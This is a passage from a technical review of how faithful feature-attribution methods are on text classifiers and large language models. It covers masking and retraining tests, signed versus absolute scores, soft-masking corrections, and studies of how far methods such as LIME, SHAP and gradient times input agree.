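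The toy classifier from the first section gives "a tedious but moving film" a logit of −0.1, which is a probability of 0.525 that the review is unfavourable. Hiding "tedious" lowers this probability to 0.130. Hiding a random word instead gives 0.522 on average, because hiding "moving" or "film" raises the probability about as much as hiding "tedious" or "but" lowers it.

The test has four common versions, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class:

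- **Comprehensiveness** is the loss from hiding the top $k$ words, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \text{top-}k})$. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the loss from keeping only the top $k$ words, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{top-}k})$. Lower is better.
- **Deletion** hides more and more words in ranked order and averages the damage along the way.
- **Insertion** starts from an empty text and restores words in ranked order.

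If "tedious" is the top word, its comprehensiveness in the toy example is 0.525 − 0.130 = 0.395. The word alone gives a probability of 0.881, so its sufficiency is 0.525 − 0.881 = −0.356. A negative value means that the rest of the review weakened the prediction.

### Masked text is unlike training text

The main flaw of the test is that masked text differs from the text the model was trained on. BERT and similar models are pretrained to predict masked words in texts with only about 12% to 15% of the tokens masked, while the test masks up to 100%. Fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, normally uses no masks, so the model may lose what it learned about the mask token. If masking a word such as "tedious" lowers accuracy, the model may have relied on the word, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its predictions.

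Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked every token of the test texts, leaving only text length as information. A sensible model would then do about as well as always guessing the most common class, but RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning.

Masking random words for comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because one set of masked texts may be stranger than the other. A method that happens to mask full stops and commas first could do more damage than random masking without having found any words that matter.

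*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2020), an influential early comparison, tested attribution methods on several types of network and found that gradient-based methods did best overall. One of its tests has this flaw, because it masked a growing share of the top-ranked words in models that had not learned to handle masks. Another measured agreement with human annotations, which is evidence of plausibility. Later studies by Bastings and colleagues, and by Madsen with other colleagues, found that the best method depends on the model and the task. In the 2024 experiments, where the model had learned to handle masks, leave-one-out did better than the gradient methods.

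### Retraining on the masked texts

One remedy is to train a new model on masked texts, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher masks the top-ranked words in every training and test text, trains a new model on the result, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on randomly masked texts. Both models have seen masks in training, so a lower accuracy for the first means that the top-ranked words carried more useful information than randomly chosen ones.

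ROAR can give a good ranking a poor score when the data set is redundant. Suppose unfavourable reviews often contain both "tedious" and "dreadful", and the original model relied on "dreadful". When "dreadful" is masked, the retrained model learns to use "tedious" instead, and its accuracy barely falls. Recursive ROAR deals with this by masking a tenth of the words, retraining, computing new scores with the new model, and repeating. The new scores should then put "tedious" near the top, so the next step masks it.

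Retraining has other costs:

- It takes a lot of computation. With ten steps and five random seeds, one method on one data set would need about 50 models.
- It tests the retrained models, and a developer usually wants to know about the model already in use.
- It can leak the correct label. The researcher computes the scores for the correct class, so the choice of masked words depends on the label. If the method masks praise in favourable reviews and criticism in unfavourable ones, the new model can learn that a review with only criticism left in it is favourable. Accuracy then stays high even though the ranking found the right words.

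### Training the model to expect masks

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by fine-tuning the original model to handle masks. They leave half of each batch of texts unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens. The model therefore learns both the normal task and how to make predictions from the words that remain. They found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. With the larger of two RoBERTa models, training sometimes failed to converge on two artificial question-answering tasks.

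Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the model. They recorded the typical range of the model's internal activations on held-out texts with random masks, then estimated how unusual the activations were on texts masked by an attribution method. The texts consistently passed only after masked fine-tuning. Passing is weak evidence that the texts were familiar, since a statistical test can miss a real difference. Fully masked texts also failed the check on a few data sets, which the researchers explained by a shortage of such texts in the reference data.

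With such a model, the masking test needs no retraining. The test masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Each step compares the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking.

Madsen and colleagues could not run the test on an ordinary RoBERTa, because it has not been fine-tuned on masked text, so nobody knows whether the same methods would perform best on it. They suspect that masked fine-tuning itself makes gradient methods more faithful, since a model that tolerates missing words is more robust. To apply the test to a classifier already in use, a developer would have to fine-tune it again.

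### Signed and absolute scores on 16 data sets

Madsen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of signed and absolute scores on text. They tested RoBERTa in two sizes (125 million and 355 million parameters) on 16 classification data sets, with five random seeds each. The data sets cover film reviews, paraphrases, logical inference, grammatical acceptability, hospital records and question answering. Where the input has two parts, such as a passage and a question, they masked only one.

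They compared nine variants of five methods:

- **Gradient norm:** the L1 or L2 norm, which has no sign.
- **Gradient times input:** signed and absolute.
- **Integrated gradients:** signed and absolute, with a zero baseline and 20 steps.
- **Leave-one-out:** with a mask in place of the token, signed and absolute.
- **Beam search:** a search for the order of masking that does the most damage. It keeps the ten best partial orders at each step, and exists only in a signed version.

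They compute gradients differently from the method in the first section. They represent each token as a list of zeros with a one at the word's place in the vocabulary, and take the gradient with respect to that list. Multiplying the gradient by the list leaves one number, which equals the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. Signed gradient times input therefore gives the same score as usual, and the absolute version drops its sign. The gradient norm changes more, because it now covers one number for each word in the vocabulary instead of one for each embedding dimension.

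The main score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for random masking and one for masking in ranked order. Let $b_i$ be the accuracy with random masks at step $i$, $p_i$ the accuracy with the method's masks, $b_I$ the accuracy with everything masked and $\Delta x$ the step size. The relative area is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \tfrac12 \Delta x\,\big[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1} - p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \tfrac12 \Delta x\,\big[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1} - b_I)\big]}$$

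The denominator is the area for an ideal method that removes all the useful information at once. A method that scores 0% is no better than random, and one with a negative score is worse.

The table shows the scores for the smaller RoBERTa. bAbI-2 consists of short computer-generated stories with a question about each.

| Method | SST2, signed | SST2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
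|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | – | 40.4 | – | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input | −12.2 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 136.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 171.3 | 54.9 | 136.0 | 96.3 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Keeping the sign instead of taking absolute values more than doubled the score of integrated gradients on SST2 and tripled that of leave-one-out. It made gradient times input, which was already weak, worse than random. On SST2, the signed and absolute intervals for gradient times input are far apart (−18.2 to −7.7 and 22.4 to 25.4). On bAbI-2, they just overlap because the signed version varied so much between seeds.

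The other data sets show the same pattern. Signed leave-one-out beat absolute leave-one-out on all 16. Signed integrated gradients beat its absolute version on 15 and lost narrowly on the grammatical acceptability test. Signed gradient times input lost to its absolute version on all 16 and scored below random on eight, though one of those eight differences from random was within the margin of error. The larger RoBERTa gave similar results on SST2, where gradient times input scored −11.4 signed and 18.0 absolute.

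Among the methods that give unsigned scores, the gradient norm did better than absolute gradient times input on 15 of the 16 data sets. It also did better on BERT in the experiments with planted shortcuts. It did better than absolute integrated gradients about as often as it did worse.

#### Why the sign hurts gradient times input

A sign is useful only if it is usually right. Madsen and colleagues call the poor result for gradient times input surprising and don't explain it. They compute new scores after every step, so an important word with a randomly wrong sign could still reach the top later. The method did worse than random, which suggests that many signs were consistently wrong.

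Layer normalisation is a possible cause. RoBERTa, like BERT, normalises the sum of word and position vectors before its first layer, so an important word's score could be large but have the wrong sign. This would also be consistent with BERT's scores ranking the planted tokens at the bottom of the list.

The results for integrated gradients also match the mathematical prediction. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had a signed score of 105.6, compared with −12.2 for gradient times input, but the two methods had the same precision in the planted-token tests on BERT. The Madsen experiments shrank only the word vector to zero, while Bastings and colleagues may have shrunk the whole sum of embeddings.

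### Why signed scores can exceed 100

The ideal method in the denominator removes all information, so the model can only guess. A signed ranking can make the model do worse than guessing because it masks the words that support the correct label first. The words that oppose that label remain, so the model may predict the opposite label.

Suppose accuracy with random masks is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 after masking none, half and all of the tokens. The denominator is then 0.2. A method that lowers accuracy to 0.5 at the halfway point has an area of 0.1 and a score of 50%. A method that lowers it to 0.2 has an area of 0.25 and a score of 125%.

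All the toy classifier's attribution scores are exact, so the signed ranking's advantage comes from the test, not from better scores. For the unfavourable class, the top two words by signed score are "tedious" and "but", and hiding them lowers the probability of that class from 0.525 to 0.109. The top two by absolute score are "tedious" and "moving", whose effects largely cancel, so hiding them lowers it only to 0.450. The absolute ranking correctly identifies the two words with the largest effects, but comprehensiveness rewards only words that push towards the class. A test of absolute rankings should measure how far the output moves in either direction.

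Madsen and colleagues say that comparing signed and absolute scores may be unfair, and they leave the decision to the reader. The test is appropriate for finding which words led to a prediction, and the signed ranking is better for that purpose if the method gets the signs right. If the question is which words affected the output at all, the test is biased against absolute scores. Because it ranks the words of one text at a time, it also can't show whether the signed mean or the mean absolute attribution is better for a whole data set.

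The number of classes limits the advantage. A model with no information gets about 51% right on SST2, and masking can push this towards zero. Such a model gets about 19% right on bAbI-2, so accuracy has less room to fall below guessing. The highest possible score, calculated from the published areas, is roughly 270% on SST2 and 165% on bAbI-2.

A small denominator can also inflate a score. Signed leave-one-out scored 323% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 171% on SST2, even though the raw area between the curves was only 26 percentage points on BoolQ and 52 on SST2. The ideal area, which is the denominator, is small on BoolQ because the model is right only 80% of the time, and always giving the most common answer is right 62% of the time. Signed percentages are therefore hard to compare across data sets.

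#### How much the winning methods owe to the test

Leave-one-out and beam search compute their scores by masking tokens, which is also how the test evaluates them. Beam search optimises the same kind of harm to the model's predictions that the test measures. Madsen and colleagues expected these methods to do best, since the model was trained to handle masks. The comparison among gradient methods is less circular, because none of them uses masks.

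Leave-one-out is also slow on long texts. Scoring IMDB's 25,000 test reviews took about 25 hours with the smaller RoBERTa, compared with 22 minutes for gradient times input and almost 7 hours for integrated gradients. Beam search was too slow for the four data sets with the longest texts.

Recursive ROAR gave lower and more variable scores for the same methods. On SST2, it gave 26.1 for the gradient norm, 18.6 for absolute gradient times input and 32.9 for absolute integrated gradients, ranking them in the same order as the table. On bAbI-3, a harder version of the story task, absolute integrated gradients scored −27.9, compared with 100.9 in the test without retraining. The two tests used different models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large means a method can look useless or nearly perfect depending on how the test handles unfamiliar masks.

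### Replacing words instead of masking them

Researchers can also avoid strange inputs by replacing the top-ranked words with others that fit the sentence. "A tedious but moving film" might become "a funny but moving film", which is ordinary text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the ratings in film reviews.

The result of masking a word depends on what replaces it. If "dreadful" replaces "tedious", the prediction will probably stay the same, and "tedious" will look unimportant. If "superb" replaces it, the change in output combines the effect of removing "tedious" with the effect of adding "superb".

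*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over all possible replacements. It uses this to score words, though the same average could serve in a test. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} \Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ at } \mu)\,\Pr(w \mid \text{the other tokens of } p)}$$

The sum covers every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The language model supplies these probabilities, so the method needs no mask token or baseline.

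Suppose a model answers "unfavourable" with probability 0.9 when the word is "tedious". Three words could fill its place: "great" with probability 0.5, "dull" with 0.3 and "tedious" itself with 0.2. With these words, the model would answer "unfavourable" with probability 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The average, weighted by the probability of each word, is 0.47, and the score is log(0.9/0.47) ≈ 0.65.

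If the other words make "tedious" nearly certain, the average barely differs from 0.9 and the score is close to zero, even if the model relies on the word. The score measures what a word adds to its context, so redundant words get low scores, as they do with leave-one-out. Computing the sum exactly would require running the model once for every word in the vocabulary at every position.

### Soft masking in language models

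Masked fine-tuning doesn't carry over directly to language models that write text from left to right, such as Llama, because their training has no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one during training, or telling a model in the prompt that some words are redacted. Recent comparisons have mostly used the models as released, so unfamiliar inputs remain a problem.

One attempt to reduce the problem keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, instead of removing the top words completely. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90% of the time, and otherwise the embedding is replaced with zeros. Soft-NS, the soft version of sufficiency, measures how much closer the model's next-word probabilities are to the original ones than if every embedding were zero. Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness, removes each word with a probability equal to its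 score and measures how much the next-word probabilities change. Higher values are better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that both measures reward methods with larger average scores. The expected share of words that survive is simply the mean score:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

If a method gives every word a high score, a test that keeps the high-scoring words keeps most of the text, so the output stays close to the original. A test that removes those words removes most of the text, so the output changes a lot.

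The paper shows this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on IMDb reviews:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |

Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention weights. Random scores contain no information about the model, but they beat every established method on Soft-NS and kept about four times as many words as gradient times input.

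#### The correction

The proposed correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so the second method keeps twice as many words on average. If the target average is 0.3, the first method's scores stay as they are. The second method's scores are raised to a power of about 2.7, which turns them into roughly 0.75, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Both methods now keep 1.2 words on average, and the order of the words hasn't changed. The paper repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

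The correction makes the amount of text equal, but the test still doesn't measure rankings alone, because two methods that rank words in the same order can get different results if their scores are spaced differently. Scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so negative scores have to be rescaled or lose their sign first. The paper acknowledges that setting embeddings to zero still produces input that no real text would.

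### Where gradient times input stands in current tests

The same paper compared nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It used two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST2), BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and two text-generation tasks. On corrected sufficiency, gradient times input was the only method in the top three for both models. It averaged 0.504 on one model and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The top methods' scores differed very little, and the paper concludes that no method dominates.

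Gradient times input did less well on corrected comprehensiveness. On one model it averaged 0.878, against 0.779 for random scores, but on the other it got 0.493, slightly below the 0.499 for random scores. On Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, it came fourth on sufficiency (0.595, against 0.510 for random scores) and was again slightly below random on comprehensiveness (0.372 against 0.377).

The paper also reports ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which depend only on how the words are ranked. The tests remove or restore 5% of the tokens at a time and measure how often the prediction flips. The table gives averages over IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ, where higher is better for deletion and lower for insertion.

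| Method | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| Attention weights | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
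| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.271 | 0.174 |

Gradient times input ranked fifth of nine on deletion for both models, and second and third on insertion, much better than its signed version did on RoBERTa. Its advantage on deletion came mostly from BoolQ, where it scored 0.296 on Llama against 0.229 for random scores. On IMDb it was only slightly ahead of random (0.193 against 0.177). It did similarly poorly in the masking tests by Jantsch and colleagues on the same Llama model.

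ReAGent, which replaces words using suggestions from RoBERTa, did barely better than random scores on Llama and worse than them on Mistral's deletion test. The experiments used reduced settings for ReAGent to save computation, so these results may underestimate it. Integrated gradients also used only 16 steps.

In the corrected tests, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. With fewer words, the highest-scored ones preserved the output no better than a random selection, which is a reason for caution when reading only the top of a ranking. The paper gives two possible explanations. The model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, which would be a problem with the test, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order, which would be a problem with the rankings.

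#### Papers that judge their own methods

Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness for both smaller models and for Llama-3.1-70B. The paper that proposes Grad-ELLM also proposes this measure, and it tunes the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines to maximize the measure for each model and data set, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings. This gives Grad-ELLM an unfair advantage, but it doesn't affect the comparison between gradient times input and random scores.

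One of these wins also depends on a single data set, BoolQ. The corrected comprehensiveness score is divided by the effect of zeroing the whole text, so it can exceed 1 when that effect is small. On one of the two smaller models, scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ and were below 0.85 on every other data set. Grad-ELLM had the highest average, 0.919, but without BoolQ its average would be about 0.55, behind attention weights and value zeroing at about 0.57.

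The results can also depend on how the model processes the masked text. A second version of the paper's test kept the attention weights from the original text, so that masking a word removed its content without redirecting attention to other words. In this version, Grad-ELLM stayed first on comprehensiveness on one model but fell to seventh of nine on the other. On sufficiency, gradient times input led the attention-weights method by 0.013 and 0.009 on the two models, compared with 0.011 and 0.006 in the normal version.

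#### Answers that take several steps

All these tests are harder to apply when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The usual approach scores the prompt's words separately for each generated word and adds up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this ignores the influence that passes through earlier generated words.

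CAGE includes influence that passes through intermediate steps. Suppose an answer depends 10% on prompt word A and 90% on an intermediate step, and that step depends 20% on A and 80% on prompt word B. The usual approach, applied to the answer alone, gives A 0.1 and B 0. CAGE gives A 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and B 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so B now ranks above A. If $M$ is the matrix of direct influences, the total influences are $M(I-M)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

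To keep these sums stable, CAGE sets all negative scores to zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that passing negative scores through several steps would make signs flip back and forth and cancel real effects, though they accept that these scores can carry valuable information. Setting them to zero gives a prompt word that made a step less likely the same score as an irrelevant word. In their own tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over the usual approach.

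## Studies of agreement between methods

Masking tests take a lot of compute, and their results depend on how the model responds to masked text. Running several methods on the same model and text and comparing their rankings takes less compute and needs no masks, retraining or planted tokens. The rankings often match poorly, and researchers disagree about what this implies.

### Measures of agreement

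In the table, two invented methods score the words of "a tedious but moving film" for the favourable class. The words are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

| Word | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | −2.0 | 1 | +1.2 | 1 |
| moving | +1.7 | 2 | +0.8 | 3 |
| film | +0.4 | 3 | +0.3 | 4 |
| but | −0.2 | 4 | −0.9 | 2 |
| a | +0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | 5 |

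*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines four measures that compare only each method's top $k$ words. With $k = 3$, method A's list is "tedious", "moving", "film", and method B's is "tedious", "but", "moving".

- **Feature agreement** is the number of words on both lists, divided by $k$. The lists share "tedious" and "moving", so it is 2/3.
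- **Rank agreement** counts a shared word only if it has the same position on both lists. Only "tedious" does, so it is 1/3.
- **Sign agreement** counts a shared word only if both scores have the same sign. Only "moving" qualifies, so it is also 1/3.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign. No word meets both conditions, so it is 0.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the words. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between a word's two ranks:

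$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

Kendall's version, written $\tau$, compares the order of each pair of words in the two rankings. Of the ten pairs here, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two are not ("moving" with "but", and "film" with "but"), so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Both versions give 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for random ones.

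The measured agreement also depends on whether we sort by signed or absolute scores. With signed scores, "tedious" is last for method A and first for method B, and Spearman's correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.

The top-$k$ measures also need a comparison with chance. Two random rankings of $n$ words share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, and their rank agreement averages $1/n$. With five words and $k = 3$, the average feature agreement between random rankings is 0.6, so the 2/3 in the example is only slightly above chance.

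### Disagreement in practice

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They typically looked at the top five to ten features. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so the measures above use only ranks and signs.

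In their text experiments, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news sentences into four topics. They explained its predictions on 7,600 test sentences with LIME, SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. They set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher among the gradient methods, for example 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input.

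Krishna and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they interpret low rank agreement as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. If one method puts an extra word at the top of its list and otherwise copies the other method's order, the two top-11 lists share ten words, but none in the same position, so rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement, which counts shared words regardless of position, is the fairer measure here. At 0.61, it is well above the roughly 0.25 expected by chance for a sentence of average length, but the methods still disagree on about four of the 11 words.

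Chance matters even more in their experiments on COMPAS, a data set of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. They used $k = 5$, at which random rankings have an average feature agreement of 0.71. That probably explains some of the gap they observed between feature agreement and the stricter measures.

They also gave 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. When participants saw disagreement and had to choose a method to rely on, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. They based the choice on a method's theory or publication date in 33% of cases, and on which explanation better matched their intuition in 32%. Neither reason is evidence of which features the model used, and choosing by intuition favours plausible rankings over faithful ones.

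Fourteen participants had met disagreements between methods in their own work. Seven had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, appears to refer to 12 of these 14 people.

### Lower agreement on transformers

Researchers debating attention weights had already used agreement between methods to test faithfulness. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient times input and leave-one-out. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the established methods correlate with each other.

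The study tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. Two of the five data sets contained film reviews, and the other three contained sentence pairs, where the model decides, for example, whether one sentence implies the other. The study used 500 texts from each data set and three trained copies of each model.

The methods included LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline and passes the difference back to the input. Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, both estimate SHAP values. The table gives the average $\tau$ on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on one set of sentence pairs (MNLI).

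| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, MNLI | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

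A $\tau$ of 0.05 means that the two methods put 52.5% of word pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. On DistilBERT, only the two pairs of methods that share most of their calculation had a $\tau$ above 0.3 on any data set. Attention weights correlated weakly with all the other methods, but so did the methods that researchers had used as the standard for judging attention. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

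These figures overstate the disagreement for someone who reads only the top of a list, because $\tau$ weights every pair of words equally. Suppose two methods agree exactly on the top two words of a 20-word sentence and order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 37 include a top word and are in the same order in both rankings, and the other 153 cancel out on average, so $\tau$ is about 0.19. For a 200-word review it would be 0.02. Similarly, in one of Neely and colleagues' examples, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", but their average $\tau$ is 0.01.

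Random ordering of unimportant words can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because when the model was an LSTM, the methods ranked even those words similarly on the same film-review sentences.

### The number of words and the length of the text

Comparing only the top $k$ words in each list avoids the problem with minor words, but requires choosing $k$. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, measured how this choice affects agreement. They trained DistilBERT on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which human annotators had marked the important words. Models trained with different random seeds can also give different rankings, so they trained ten and used the most typical one.

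Their measure, agreement@k, gives a word 1 if it is on both lists and 0.5 if it is on only one, then averages over all the words on either list. For two lists that share $o$ words, this gives

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{o + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(k-o)}{2k-o} = \frac{k}{2k-o}$$

The measure ranges from 0.5, when the lists share no words, to 1, when they are identical. It is 0.75 for the two lists in the first example.

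LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially for small $k$. Every pair that included gradient times input or integrated gradients was in the lowest group, and the remaining pairs were in between. Agreement in the middle and lowest groups rose with $k$. Krishna and colleagues had found the closest agreement among gradient methods instead, so which methods look alike seems to depend on the model and the data. (Kamp and colleagues' version of integrated gradients leaves out the final multiplication by the input and treats the multiplied version as a separate method.)

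Text length has a similar effect to $k$. The e-SNLI texts have between 5 and 113 tokens. With $k = 4$, any two top-four lists for a five-token text share at least three words, so their agreement is at least 0.8 even if the methods are unrelated. In a 113-token text, two random top-four lists usually share no words, and their agreement is close to 0.5. The average agreement on a data set therefore depends partly on the length of its texts.

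Kamp and colleagues propose choosing $k$ separately for each text and method. A token counts as important if its score is above the average for the text and higher than the scores of both its neighbours. Compared with fixed values of $k$ from 1 to 5, this improved the agreement of gradient times input with the other methods, summed over pairs of methods, by 0.10 at $k = 1$ and 0.01 at $k = 5$.

Part of this gain comes from longer lists, which overlap more by chance. The rule selected 7.3 tokens on average for integrated gradients and 4.5 for SHAP. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) checked for this effect by shuffling each method's scores within each text. Gradient times input had an agreement of 0.59 with a shuffled copy of itself and 0.56 to 0.60 with the other methods. Integrated gradients agreed with no other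 method more than with its own shuffled copy. Replacing the average of all scores with the average of the positive ones shortened the lists to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, and every method then agreed more with the other methods than with its shuffled copy.

#### Summaries of news articles

*Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) compared how LIME, Grad-SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention weights ranked whole sentences by their importance for a generated summary. The study used 500 articles from each of two data sets. BART summarised BBC articles averaging 431 words (XSum), and PEGASUS summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles averaging 760 words.

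Agreement was lower on the longer articles. The highest feature agreement with $k = 11$, between attention and DeepLIFT, was 0.75 on the BBC articles and 0.6 on the longer ones. Spearman's correlation for the same pair fell from 0.64 to 0.38. Aswani and Shetty attribute the difference to length and complexity, but the two data sets also differed in the model used and the kind of summary. Two top-11 lists overlap less by chance when the article is longer, which would explain some of the drop in feature agreement but not the drop in correlation.

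They then divided each article into groups of related sentences, explained each group separately and averaged the results. For attention and Grad-SHAP on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, feature agreement at $k = 4$ rose from 0.33 to 0.67. But the top four sentences in two random rankings of a six-sentence group overlap by 67% on average, compared with 13% for a 30-sentence article. Rank correlation, which has a chance level of zero at any length, did not improve. For attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles, it fell to 0.43. The gain in feature agreement may therefore come mostly from the shorter lists.

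None of these studies tested a current large language model, but the insertion tests on Llama and Mistral give indirect evidence that attribution methods disagree on such models. ReAGent scored close to random and gradient times input scored much better, so the two methods must have ranked the words differently.

### Different methods favour different words

Kamp and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in the disagreement by counting how often each type of word appeared among each method's top four tokens, using the same model and data as before. Punctuation marks made up about 10% of the tokens picked by gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, and a smaller share of those picked by LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient. Almost every text contains two sentences that end in a full stop, so punctuation gives the model little evidence of whether the sentences contradict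 each other. Kamp and colleagues suspect that some methods find the right region of a sentence but not the exact word.

Attribution methods can pick different words within the same phrase, such as "the ships". One study examined two-word phrases made of a determiner ("the", "a") and a noun, keeping those in which the gradient, gradient times input, LIME and SHAP had each picked at least one of the words. The gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of 1,963 cases. In 899 of these, gradient times input picked the determiner. A comparison of single words counts each such case as a disagreement, although both methods picked a word from the same phrase.

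They therefore divided the texts into phrases and counted a phrase as important if a method picked any token in it. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. Random lists of four tokens gave baselines of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so agreement seems to exceed chance by more for phrases (0.12) than for tokens (0.07).

That baseline is too low, however, because the 0.61 and 0.69 come from the variable lists, which are longer. The shuffled scores are a fairer comparison because they keep each method's own list lengths. They give an average agreement of about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the measured agreement is about 0.03 higher in both cases. The study shows that the methods tend to select different kinds of words, but it does not show that they agree much better on phrases than on single words.

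### Settings within one method

Changing a method's settings can also change its ranking. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared two ways of reducing a token's scores for each embedding dimension to one number, the mean and the L2 norm. For gradient times input, the mean is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it gives the same ranking as the dot product. The norm drops the sign of each dimension's product, as Pala and colleagues' method does.

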